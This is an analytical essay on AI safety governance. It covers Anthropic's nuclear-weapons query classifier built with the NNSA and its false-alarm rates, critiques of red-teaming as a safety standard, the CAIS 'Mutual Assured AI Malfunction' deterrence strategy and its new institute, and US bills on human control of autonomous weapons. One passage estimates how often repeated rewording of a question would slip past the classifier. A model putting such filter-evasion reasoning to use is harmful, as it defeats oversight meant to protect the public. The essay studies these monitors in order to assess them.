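The partners still had to test the classifier. The NNSA couldn't reveal classified material, and Anthropic did not want to hand over its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore used examples from the NNSA to generate artificial test prompts, ran them through the classifier and sent the agency the results. NNSA staff checked the classifier's labels, Anthropic improved the classifier, and they repeated the process.

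In these tests the classifier caught 94.8% of the nuclear weapons queries and did not flag any harmless prompts. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct.

The claim of no false positives is weaker than it sounds because the test included few harmless prompts. With no false positives, all the errors must have been missed weapons queries. If missing 5.2% of those queries made 3.8% of all labels wrong, then about 73% of the prompts were weapons queries (3.8 / 5.2 ≈ 0.73). According to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, there were more than 300 prompts, so only around 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations would still make no mistakes on 80 of them about 45% of the time (0.99^80 ≈ 0.45).

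The classifier made some mistakes when Anthropic tried it on a percentage of Claude's conversations. During a period of news about the Middle East, it flagged some users who were only discussing events. Another system then summarised several flagged conversations together, and this step correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's own testers, who were sending dangerous prompts and did not know it was running. This is encouraging, but Anthropic's announcement contains no error rates for real conversations.

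### Why rare dangers produce many false alarms

Very few chatbot users want to build a nuclear weapon, so even a very accurate filter will mostly flag innocent people. Suppose that one conversation in 100,000 is dangerous, and that a filter catches 95% of dangerous conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Out of 10 million conversations, it would catch 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and wrongly flag about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of the flagged conversations would be dangerous.

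These numbers are illustrative, and the result depends mainly on how often the filter flags harmless conversations.

| Harmless conversations flagged | False alarms in 10 million conversations | False alarms for each true one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | about 1,050 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | about 105 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | about 11 |
| 0.001% | 100 | about 1 |

Raising the detection rate from 95% to 100% would barely help, since it would add only five true alarms to the 95. With about 80 harmless test prompts, Anthropic and the NNSA could not have told which row of this table applied. They would need to test about 3,000 harmless prompts without a false alarm to be reasonably confident that the false-alarm rate was below 0.1%.

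A filter with 105 false alarms for each true one would be a poor basis for banning users or reporting them to the police, but it can still help choose which conversations to examine more closely. If a second check cleared 99% of the false alarms and kept all the true ones, about 100 false alarms would remain alongside the 95 true ones, few enough for people to review by hand. Anthropic's summarising step is a second check of this kind, although the company did not say how many false alarms it clears.

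Anthropic planned to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, so that other developers could build similar filters with the NNSA. This largely solves the problem of secrecy for the agency and the companies, but outside researchers still can't see the list of warning signs and must trust Anthropic and the NNSA's account of how well the filter works.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

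Khlaaf and Myers West object to AI developers and their allies setting the standard they then claim to meet. They start from Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped to found modern risk analysis. Starr thought technologists in a democracy should estimate a danger and let society decide how much of it to tolerate, which in practice means elected representatives and regulators consulting experts and the public. He considered it a mark of an autocratic society for technical experts to make that decision as well. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people, roughly the risk people already accept in everyday life.

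According to Khlaaf and Myers West, governments have never had this debate about AI, so AI developers and safety organisations have set their own standards and replaced established engineering tests with "capability evaluations" and "red-teaming". In cybersecurity, a red team stages an attack on an organisation to see whether its staff detect and respond to it. In AI, the term usually means prompting a model to see whether it produces something harmful, without specifying where people will use the model or what harm a failure there would cause.

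Khlaaf and Myers West compare this unfavourably with aviation, where regulators approve a particular aircraft design against requirements for that kind of aircraft, not for vehicles in general. They argue that a model's score on general puzzles is poor evidence of how it would perform in a military job. Their most serious example is the Israeli army's use of AI models in Gaza to transcribe and translate intercepted communications, which then helped to identify targets. Such models are known to be less accurate in Arabic. A general benchmark might not expose that weakness, but a test of the actual system on Arabic recordings of the quality soldiers would use probably would.

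They also think the looser meaning of "safety" has made the word easier to dismiss. At the Paris summit, Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future and that building things such as reliable power plants would. But power plants are reliable largely because of the safety engineering he seemed to be dismissing. If officials had understood "safety" as engineers do, Kyle and Lutnick might have had less reason to drop the word.

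### Do the older methods fit?

Defenders of capability tests can reply that traditional methods were designed for machines with a known purpose. An engineer can list what a reactor's cooling system has to do and estimate how often it will fail. A general-purpose model may write school essays for one user and computer code for another, and its developer can't list every use before release. Whoever decides whether to release it would still find it useful to know whether it could help an amateur make a nerve agent.

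A single failure rate is also harder to interpret when someone is trying to cause the failure. The nuclear classifier missed 5.2% of weapons queries, which would put it in the lowest of four grades (1% to 10%) on the engineering scale that Khlaaf and Myers West reproduce. But a cooling pump usually breaks down without anyone trying to break it, whereas a user who wants bomb designs can keep rewording a question. If each attempt had an independent 5.2% chance of getting through, someone who tried 20 times would have about a 66% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.948^20). But most of those attempts would set off the filter, so the company would have many chances to notice.

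Government testers also still use the older engineering methods. The UK institute's research agenda describes using fault tree analysis, in which engineers start from a failure and work backwards through the events that could cause it. The institute also uses System-Theoretic Process Analysis. Both methods come from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Khlaaf and Myers West nonetheless include the institute among the bodies that have taken the wrong approach. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025) lists system safety assessment and verification among its priorities for AI safety research. At least some of the safety field is therefore trying to adapt engineering methods to AI instead of replacing them.

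This only partly answers the criticism. Khlaaf and Myers West accept that applying systematic safety thinking to capability evaluations can be constructive, but deny that the result shows a system is safe for a particular use. They are right. If an army wants a language model to translate intercepted calls, it knows the task, the users and the consequences of failure. It can test the whole system as it would any other equipment, and a good result from the UK institute would be no substitute for that test. If developers reply that the model is too general to test this way, the army has reason to doubt whether it should use the model, or at least to restrict it to tasks on which it passes.

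The critics are less convincing on whether a company should release a general-purpose model at all. Their preferred methods need a specific use, but this decision covers many uses that nobody has specified yet. Capability tests can help find the worst of these uses, though imperfectly. Khlaaf and Myers West admit that governments could take decades to agree on acceptable levels of risk. Dropping the tests until then would leave officials knowing less about what the models can do.

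Their point about who sets the limits applies to both decisions and to the nuclear classifier. Anthropic and the NNSA measured how many weapons queries the classifier missed, but Anthropic did not report any limit that a public body had set beforehand. Congress or a regulator could decide what share of dangerous queries a classifier may miss and how many innocent users it may flag, even if the test prompts must stay secret. The NNSA could then test the classifier on a set of prompts large enough to measure both rates, and publish whether it passed.

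## The Center for AI Safety's deterrence proposal and defence institute

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale ...". The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. In March 2025 the director of CAIS, Dan Hendrycks, co-wrote a strategy for national security officials in which rival states deter each other from racing to superintelligence by threatening sabotage. In June 2026 CAIS announced a new institute in Washington to help the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies acquire and use frontier AI.

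A serious weakness of the strategy is that a threat strong enough to stop a determined rival could also start a war. The institute is too new to judge by results, but its aim of helping to protect American AI from sabotage is hard to reconcile with the strategy, which relies on leaving AI projects exposed to sabotage.

### From an extinction warning to a strategy

Unlike the 2023 statement, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gave officials a three-part plan: deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness. The paper defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Eric Schmidt is the former Google chief, and Alexandr Wang founded Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers and also works for the Pentagon.

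"Superintelligence Strategy" rejects several alternatives, including a moratorium on development and an American project modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach superintelligence first. It argues that China would detect such a project and act before it succeeded.

Deterrence deals with rival states, while nonproliferation deals with terrorists and others who might use AI to make a biological weapon or attack infrastructure. Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to keep track of advanced chips, which they compare to the fissile material in a bomb. They also want developers to secure their models' weights and build in safeguards against malicious use. The United States and China could agree on much of this, since neither wants terrorists to have such weapons.

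Competitiveness means using AI to strengthen a country's economy and armed forces. For example, *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that the United States make more of its own AI chips, because a Chinese attack on Taiwan could cut off the supply. It also recommends that the country secure its supply of drones and carefully bring AI into military command.

An official could accept nonproliferation and competitiveness without believing that anyone will build superintelligence. Deterrence is harder to argue for because it only makes sense if one country could use AI to gain decisive power over the others. CAIS promoted all three together. Its advocacy arm, the CAIS Action Fund, urged policymakers to implement the strategy, and Hendrycks explained it on a podcast from Lawfare, a publication on law and national security.

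### How the threat of sabotage would work

The proposal's central idea is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) use the term "intelligence recursion" for handing all AI research over to AI systems. If an American company did this, its research could speed up so much that a lead of a few months became decisive. If the company kept control of the result, the United States could overpower China and might neutralise its nuclear weapons. If the company lost control, China would suffer along with everyone else. China therefore has reason to stop the project either way.

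China could start with steps well short of war. Its spies would find out what the company was doing, and then insiders or hackers might quietly corrupt the training data so that the model performed badly. If that failed, China could openly launch cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling system or the power plants that supply it. A missile strike would come near the top of this escalation ladder, followed by attacks on targets unrelated to AI.

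American leaders who foresaw all this would not start the project. Chinese leaders would hold back for the same reason, so neither country would race for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues think a rough form of this standoff already exists and that states should make it more stable. They say they are describing what frightened states would do, not calling for attacks.

MAIM only roughly resembles mutual assured destruction, because a state attacks before its rival's project succeeds instead of retaliating after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this pre-emptive approach to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

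The threat works only under certain conditions, and the authors give reasons to expect each of them.

| Condition | Reason to expect it |
|---|---|
| States can see each other's AI projects | Most AI companies have weak security, and intelligence agencies already spy on them |
| Sabotage is feasible | The largest data centres are too big and hot to hide or bury easily, and few suppliers make the best chips |
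| The threat is credible | A state that expects a rival to dominate it has a strong motive to act |
| Both sides know the red lines | Fully automated AI research is a recognisable activity, and inspections could help to identify it |
| Escalation stays limited | Each side knows the ladder in advance, can rely on cyberattacks, and builds data centres far from cities |

### When sabotage pays

China's choice in this example comes down to an inequality. Let *L* be what China would lose if the United States came to dominate it, and *p* the chance of this if China does nothing. Let *C* be the cost of the attack, *E* the damage if it led to a wider conflict, and *q* the chance that it would. Sabotage pays when

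*pL* > *C* + *qE*

For instance, if *L* is 100, *p* is 30%, *C* is 2, *E* is 80 and *q* is 20%, China expects to lose 30 by waiting and 18 by attacking, so it attacks.

This assumes that the attack removes all the danger. If it removes only a fraction *r*, the left side becomes *rpL*. An attack that halved the danger would spare China a loss of 15 but impose one of 18, so China would do better to wait. If nuclear war would be as bad for China as American domination, and the attack does China little other harm, the inequality reduces to *rp* > *q*. Sabotage is then worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of domination by more than it raises the chance of nuclear war.

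A threat that is worth carrying out may still fail to deter. Suppose the United States would gain *G* from superintelligence, and expects sabotage to stop its project with probability *s*. Let *K* be what the United States would lose in an attack beyond the project itself. If giving up the race is worth zero, racing pays when

(1 − *s*)*G* > *sK*

If an attack destroys the project but does the United States no other harm, then *K* is zero and racing is the better choice at any value of *s* below 100%. Even if sabotage would succeed 90% of the time, *K* would have to exceed a ninth of what the United States hoped to gain from superintelligence for the threat to deter it. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND made the same objection, arguing that a state that stops its project voluntarily ends up about as badly off as one that loses it to sabotage, so the threat gives it little reason to stop.

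China could raise *K* by threatening power grids, ports or military bases. But such attacks would also make a wider war more likely, which raises *q* and so makes China less willing to carry out the threat. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, reaches much the same conclusion without the algebra in *Refining MAIM* (2025). MIRI analyst David Abecassis expects that sabotage would only delay AI projects, so he thinks deterrence would have to rely on threats of wider punishment, which are more dangerous.

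Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage is useful even against a rival who keeps racing. The rival would have to spend money protecting its project, and would reveal its intentions if it continued through several rounds of sabotage. This is reasonable, but it is a weaker claim than the one in the original strategy, because it treats sabotage as a way to slow a race that deterrence has failed to prevent.

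### Red lines and hidden projects

Fully automated AI research is a poor red line because it comes so late. MIRI argues that a state that waited for it would have very little time to respond, and might not notice it. Developers also automate their research gradually. A company might let AI systems write most of its code in one year and design most of its experiments in the next, without taking a step large enough to justify an attack. A foreign government would have to judge from a distance what a new model could do, even though developers themselves often can't predict this.

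Inspections would help, but MIRI finds the argument for them circular. China has to get inspections by threatening to attack if the United States crosses the line, but it needs those inspections to know whether that has happened.

On timing, Hendrycks and Khoja fairly reply that most projections allow months or years between automated research and superintelligence. They also argue that a vague threat can still work. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested exactly how destructive it would have to be. This example shows that a vague threat can deter an attack, which is a fairly distinct event, but it is weaker evidence that such a threat could deter a gradual process that every AI company already has commercial reasons to continue.

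MIRI would move the line much earlier, to the making of advanced chips or the gathering of large numbers of them in data centres, which other states can monitor far more easily. MIRI admits that this would delay other benefits of AI. The change would also turn deterrence into something close to a ban. MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed enforcing such limits by force before MAIM, calling in 2023 for an international moratorium whose members would "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

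Sabotage would be harder if a developer spread its computing power across many sites. Developers can also restart a damaged training run from a saved copy. MIRI notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. In war games that Abecassis took part in, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed the projects but didn't stop them. He acknowledges that there were few of these games.

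The case for deterrence is stronger for the near future. The largest training runs still depend on huge data centres above ground. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building one underground would take several times as long, and a rival could sabotage it during construction. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a December 2025 review of the debate, Delaney adds that a saboteur might not need to destroy anything. China could hide malicious code in an American model, or just claim that it had, and the Pentagon might then hesitate to use the model.

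### The danger of attacking too early

A state that expects a rival to disperse or bury its data centres has a reason to attack before the work is finished. Rehman and colleagues worry that a government with poor intelligence might attack a project that posed no threat. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that early or mistaken attacks are a danger, but attribute it to the race to superintelligence rather than to MAIM. They also suggest that Russia, with its weak AI industry, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of sabotaging or stealing the best models.

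They are right that fear of a rival's AI could lead to conflict even if no one had proposed MAIM, but the proposal should be judged by whether preparing for sabotage makes that conflict less likely. They propose escalating slowly and continuing to talk, so that each small attack warns the rival before a larger one. But they also say that deterrence can work without the victim knowing who attacked, and the original paper recommends cyberattacks that leave few signs of intrusion. If the rival mistakes such an attack for a software fault, it gets no warning. A developer who expects sabotage might also mistake an ordinary fault for an attack.

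The forum post *the jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* claims that MAIM does not settle into a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. Taken literally, this is too strong, because every game with finitely many players and options has such an equilibrium. But in some games, every equilibrium involves choosing at random, which here could mean attacking some of the time. The post's warning about miscalculation is more persuasive than its formal claim.

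Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is one of the few participants in the debate to give numerical estimates. He assumes that the United States leads in AI and that China is considering sabotage.

| Step | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects a unilateral American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless | 70% |
| If so, China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | 60% |
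| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

Multiplying these gives about 25%, which Delaney calls the chance that MAIM slows AI by at least six months. By his definitions, however, the first two steps are enough for a delay of that length, and their combined probability is 42%. The 25% is the chance that the United States also backs down. In the remaining 17%, China does serious damage and the United States does not back down, which might start a war. These are one researcher's guesses, but they suggest that a serious attempt at sabotage would fail to bring about a settlement about 40% of the time.

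### The Frontier Security Institute

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) announced its Frontier Security Institute (FSI) on 2 June 2026, in *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President*. CAIS calls the institute a "translation layer" between the companies that develop frontier AI and the officials who have to buy, govern and use it. Its executive director, Isaac Harris, spent 23 years in the Navy and commanded a destroyer. He then advised the defense secretary on China and technology security, and worked for the House committee on China. Its chief operating officer, Jeremy Pelter, has been acting commerce secretary, and its director of research, Aaron Frank, came from RAND.

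In 2018 Seth Baum advised safety organisations to patiently build relationships inside the security agencies. CAIS has taken a quicker approach by hiring people who already have those relationships.

*Frontier AI Meets National Security*, a May 2026 preview of the Frontier Security Institute's website, gives three reasons why such a body is needed: AI companies risk breaking competition law if they share findings directly, they are reluctant to speak publicly about a rival's capabilities or threats that their own systems reveal, and the government lacks the technical staff to keep up. The institute would therefore collect findings from several companies, remove the names, and put the results in a form officials can use. For example, if three developers had each found that their models could help an amateur attack a water plant, the Pentagon could learn that the problem was widespread without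 any of them admitting it publicly.

An intermediary is needed, though less than the preview suggests. Companies already share some safety work through the Frontier Model Forum, and Anthropic built its nuclear filter directly with a government agency. If the intermediary removes names, an official who learns that a model is dangerous won't know which company to call. An intermediary would help most with weaknesses that several models share, and least when a single company has a problem it would prefer to hide.

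The institute also planned a week-long course on AI policy for federal officials, developed with George Mason University, and research on how AI affects the balance between nuclear powers. This research could help answer the critics of MAIM. The preview calls it the first sustained research programme on AI and deterrence, though RAND and others had already written a lot on the subject.

The institute's most promising plan, from a safety point of view, is a framework for testing models in particular national security uses. Khlaaf and Myers West want the military to test a system for the job it will do, and this framework could help. But the institute planned to build it with Scale AI, the Pentagon supplier that Wang founded. The framework should apply the same standards to every supplier, which is harder to guarantee when a partner in building it has its own products to sell.

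In July 2026 the Frontier Security Institute named its first 14 fellows, who advise on its studies, briefings and war games. They include two former CIA analysts, a former adviser on chip export controls, a designer of war games for the White House and several people from RAND and DARPA. Some have tested AI systems for the military or studied advanced AI. None of the published biographies mentions work at a frontier AI developer or research on loss of control, so the institute will presumably depend on CAIS and AI companies for that expertise.

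### Reducing risk and seeking advantage

CAIS exists to reduce large-scale risks from AI, while the institute exists to help the security services "acquire, govern, and utilize" it. *Built for the decisions that actually get made*, another page of the Frontier Security Institute's preview, states that "AI Safety is the larger mission". But in the announcement of the fellows, Harris said that frontier AI gives national security "an extraordinary advantage" and that the fellows could help the government seize it. The announcement promised to help the government field AI with confidence and strengthen its position against adversaries, and did not mention loss of control.

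CAIS could reasonably argue that the two aims support each other, because the armed forces will adopt AI anyway and officials who understand its failures are less likely to rely on it where it is dangerous. The practitioners in IST's survey wanted both faster adoption and better testing.

The aims of reducing risk and gaining advantage can conflict when a test goes badly. A model might translate most intercepted messages well but invent details in a few. An adviser who cares mainly about risk would recommend withholding it, while one who cares mainly about advantage might recommend using it with a human checker. The second recommendation can be right, but officials will more readily invite back an adviser who usually finds a way to use the system, and this could influence the institute's advice without anyone intending it.

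Security is a more immediate problem, because the institute wants to help the government protect frontier AI from theft and sabotage, while MAIM depends on rivals being able to sabotage each other's projects. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to harden their own projects so much that a rival sees it as a drastic escalation. Delaney takes this logic further, suggesting that supporters of MAIM should oppose the highest level of cybersecurity for AI developers. Almost every other safety organisation that works with officials tells them the opposite.

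One compromise would be to protect models against terrorists and criminals while leaving large projects open to disruption by another great power. In a precedent that Hendrycks and colleagues cite, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences so that each would stay vulnerable to the other. But they did so by treaty, after years of negotiation, and the United States withdrew in 2002. An institute that advises the Pentagon would find it very hard to recommend leaving China able to disable American data centres.

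### Money and independence

*The Team*, another page of the Frontier Security Institute preview, says that CAIS funds the institute and calls it an "independently governed affiliate" with its own leaders and editorial standards. It does not give a budget or name CAIS's own donors. Separate governance may keep CAIS from editing the institute's reports, but the institute depends on CAIS for money and so has good reason to avoid a serious quarrel with it.

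The institute also claims to have no commercial pressure and no "contracting incentive". Yet its fellows may be employed by AI companies or defence contractors, and according to the preview they are expected to help federal partners with buying and testing. If the institute came to depend on government work, it would have a contracting incentive. Publishing its donors, its contracts and its fellows' employers would help outsiders judge its independence. David Skaggs suggested similar disclosure for congressional fellows.

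The institute's claim to be neutral ground for AI companies is harder to defend because CAIS is its parent. CAIS also campaigns in public, and its *Newsroom* carries the headline "Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company" over an item about a coalition challenging the company's safety branding. CAIS's new president, Devin Kim, came from xAI, an Anthropic competitor, and previously worked at Scale AI. Anthropic might reasonably hesitate to give its unpublished findings to a CAIS affiliate.

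The institute has so far published little beyond appointments and plans. In early December 2026, the CAIS newsroom listed nothing about the institute's work since its launch. This is weak evidence of inactivity, because the institute intends to do much of its work in closed meetings and private briefings. But that secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether the institute reduces risk or mainly helps the Pentagon adopt AI faster. The most convincing evidence that it reduces risk would be a published assessment in which it advised officials not to field a system they wanted.

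## Human control of weapons in the US defence bill and in treaty talks

Senators and arms control campaigners have tried different ways of keeping people in control of weapons. A US Senate committee took the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, made it more specific and put it into the annual defence bill. At the United Nations talks in Geneva, campaigners have spent about 13 years asking for a treaty, but the United States and Russia still refuse to agree to a binding one. By early December 2026, Congress had not passed the bill, and countries at the Geneva talks had agreed only to continue them until 2028.

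The Senate text has come closer to becoming law mainly because it would restrict the military less. It would ban AI from deciding to launch nuclear weapons, which the Pentagon already says it will not allow. For most other weapons, it would let the Pentagon decide how much human involvement is enough.

### The Pentagon's existing rule

Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, covers weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Its main requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a paper for the Geneva talks in 2018, the United States explained that "appropriate" is a flexible term and the right level depends on the weapon and the situation. A person does not have to approve every attack. A commander might exercise judgment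 by deciding where to switch a weapon on, for how long and against what kind of target, and then let it choose the individual targets.

Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before development, and again before the military fields them. One of the three at the first stage is Emil Michael, who is also responsible for speeding up AI adoption. The directive exempts some defensive weapons from these reviews, such as supervised systems that protect bases and ships from attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. The deputy secretary can also waive the reviews for urgent military needs.

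According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" has lacked a clear definition. The directive is an internal rule, so a defense secretary can rewrite it without asking Congress. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board also seems free to waive the directive's reviews. This is probably the best reason to put its requirements into law, even if the wording hardly changes.

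### Who decides on a nuclear launch

The Biden administration promised in its 2022 review of nuclear policy to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. A later president could drop that promise, so in April 2023 Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck, three Democrats and a Republican, introduced a bill to make it law. It would have barred federal spending on using an autonomous weapon not under "meaningful human control" to launch a nuclear weapon, or to select or engage targets for a launch. Congress did not pass the bill.

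After meeting in Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi announced that they agreed humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. They signed no treaty and set up no means of checking compliance. Neither side gave anything up, since neither had shown any wish to let a machine decide whether to use the weapons. But China's agreement helps supporters of a legal ban by weakening the objection that a ban would put the United States at a disadvantage.

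The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the fiscal 2027 defence bill, finished in June 2026, would ban the Pentagon from using AI or autonomous technology for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". If the ban were enacted, a later administration would have to change the law before building an automatic retaliation system. Such a system is plausible, since the Soviet Union built a partly automatic one in the 1980s.

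The Senate ban is narrower than the 2023 bill because it leaves out targeting. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had introduced a separate bill on 2 June to ban the use of AI in nuclear targeting, but the Arms Control Association notes that the committee did not adopt that part. A president might have only minutes to respond to a warning of attack. If an AI system assessed the warning, ranked the targets and recommended a strike, and the president accepted the recommendation, the military would have obeyed the law because a human made the decision. Many practitioners in IST's survey worried about wrong recommendations of this kind, and the Senate text would do little to prevent them.

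### What the Senate committee wrote

Senate Democrats introduced several bills on military AI in early June. Mark Kelly of Arizona, a former Navy combat pilot, introduced one on 4 June to set requirements for "human judgment in the use of force by autonomous weapon systems" (U.S. Senate, *S. 4682*, 2026). Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, and Chris Coons, his counterpart on the defence spending subcommittee, introduced another on 8 June. The committee's Republican majority accepted most of the Reed-Coons bill and substantial parts of Kelly's, and the committee finished drafting the defence bill two days later. It then sent the bill to the Senate by 18 votes to 9.

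The bill keeps the directive's phrase about human judgment and adds "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". The Pentagon would have to design and use autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise that responsibility. Small Wars Journal (2026) quotes Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Tbilisi, who thought Congress was responding to a fear that these weapons could kill civilians "without any clear human decision-maker in the chain".

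But a person can be responsible for a weapon without being able to control it. A commander could face a court martial over an attack that nobody had time to stop. So the more detailed requirements matter more than the new phrase. Human operators must be able to supervise the system, intervene or shut it down, and take manual control if something fails. The system must give them enough data to monitor it, and must keep records of the data and logic it used to select targets. It must also comply with the law of armed conflict, the rules of engagement and Pentagon policy.

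The committee would write the directive's review process into law and set criteria for testing. The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to check that each system works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy that adapts. This is close to the job-specific testing that Khlaaf and Myers West want. However, the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, and the legal duty to test would be worth much less if the office had too few people to carry it out.

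The text also creates a repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Airlines have long used reports of near misses to find faults before they kill anyone, and the military could do the same. For example, if an interceptor locks on to a friendly aircraft, the incident might reveal a flaw shared by every interceptor of that type, even if the operator stopped it in time. But soldiers and suppliers will report such errors only if they don't expect to be punished or lose a contract.

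The same committee also largely endorses the Pentagon's embrace of lethal autonomous weapons and urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. The contents list of *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) includes both "Requirements for human oversight of use of force" and the "Establishment of United States Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command". The committee hoped that this command would "encourage the Department to adopt the future of warfare", according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. Senators can consistently want both more autonomous weapons and better controls on them, but the bill offers very little to someone who thinks the military should not build such weapons at all.

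### Who influenced the text

Most of the Senate text comes from the senators' own bills and from Pentagon policy, and any contribution from safety nonprofits is hard to find. The clearest influence from the safety side came from a company. Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) links the text to Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The text covers both subjects. It would ban using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States, and would ban lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". Anthropic's public refusal seems to have moved senators more quickly than years of briefings had, though several of them were already interested.

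Outside groups have mostly analysed the text or asked Congress for more. The Arms Control Association, founded in 1971 and focused mainly on nuclear weapons, pointed out that the surveillance clause is less specific than those in other Democratic proposals. The Institute for Law & AI, a think tank that works on the legal side of AI risk, has followed the AI provisions in both chambers' bills. In October the Center for American Progress urged Congress to include "robust guardrails" in the final version, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026). That think tank is close to the Democratic Party, and safety is only one of its concerns.

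### The bill in December 2026

A dispute over the war with Iran has delayed the AI provisions. On 14 July Senate Democrats blocked debate on the whole defence bill, which contains rules on autonomous weapons from two Democrats, Reed and Coons. The vote was 50 to 46 in favour of debate, short of the 60 votes needed. CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026) attributes this to opposition to the Trump administration's handling of the war. Democrats also objected to the cost.

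The House passed its version of the bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that it would create a programme to report and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities throughout the Pentagon. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems* reports that the House bill also requires the Pentagon to update its policies on AI and autonomous weapons. Incident reporting seems the most likely of the Senate's safeguards to survive, because both chambers want some form of it. The detailed requirements for human control are less likely to survive. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, found the House generally friendlier to industry and the Senate sometimes more rigid.

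On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took a procedural step towards combining the defence bill with temporary government funding, because existing funding was due to run out on 11 December. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reports that he thought the defence bill was ready to pass if it could be attached to other legislation. But the parties still disagreed about money and limits on the war, and neither chamber had voted on a final text. Some lawmakers feared that Congress would fail to pass a defence bill for the first time in decades, according to Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026).

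If the bill fails, its AI provisions will lapse when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, so the senators who wrote most of the safeguards could reintroduce them, perhaps in a stronger form. The safeguards would still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon is setting up the new command. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* describes a memo of 3 December with plans to establish a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. The Pentagon still wants Congress to give the command the power to buy equipment, but the expansion of autonomous weapons has begun without the bill. The new legal limits have not taken effect.

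### From an open letter to a treaty campaign

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) brought many AI researchers into the debate with an open letter in July 2015. The letter called for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". Its signatories included Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind. It argued that if any major power developed these weapons, others would follow, and that the weapons would soon be cheap because they need no rare materials. It compared them to the Kalashnikov rifle, which spread to armies, militias and criminals worldwide.

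FLI and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell made a short film about this fear, *Slaughterbots*, which they showed at the Geneva talks in November 2017. In the film, unknown attackers use swarms of tiny drones with facial recognition and explosives to murder politicians and students. FLI released a sequel in 2021. Its 2023 film about AI in military command ends in nuclear war.

Paul Scharre, who had led the Pentagon group that drafted Directive 3000.09, criticised the first film in IEEE Spectrum. He doubted that governments would mass-produce such drones and let terrorists obtain them, and argued that defences as simple as nets would stop many of the drones. Russell and his colleagues replied that the technology was close and that defences would not protect everyone. The film made the danger vivid to the public but was easy for military experts to dismiss. A film about unintended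 harm, the subject Baum recommended, would have been much duller, but officials would probably have found it harder to reject.

The main campaign for a treaty is Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of nonprofits that began work in 2013. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants much the same, including a ban on weapons whose effects are unpredictable.

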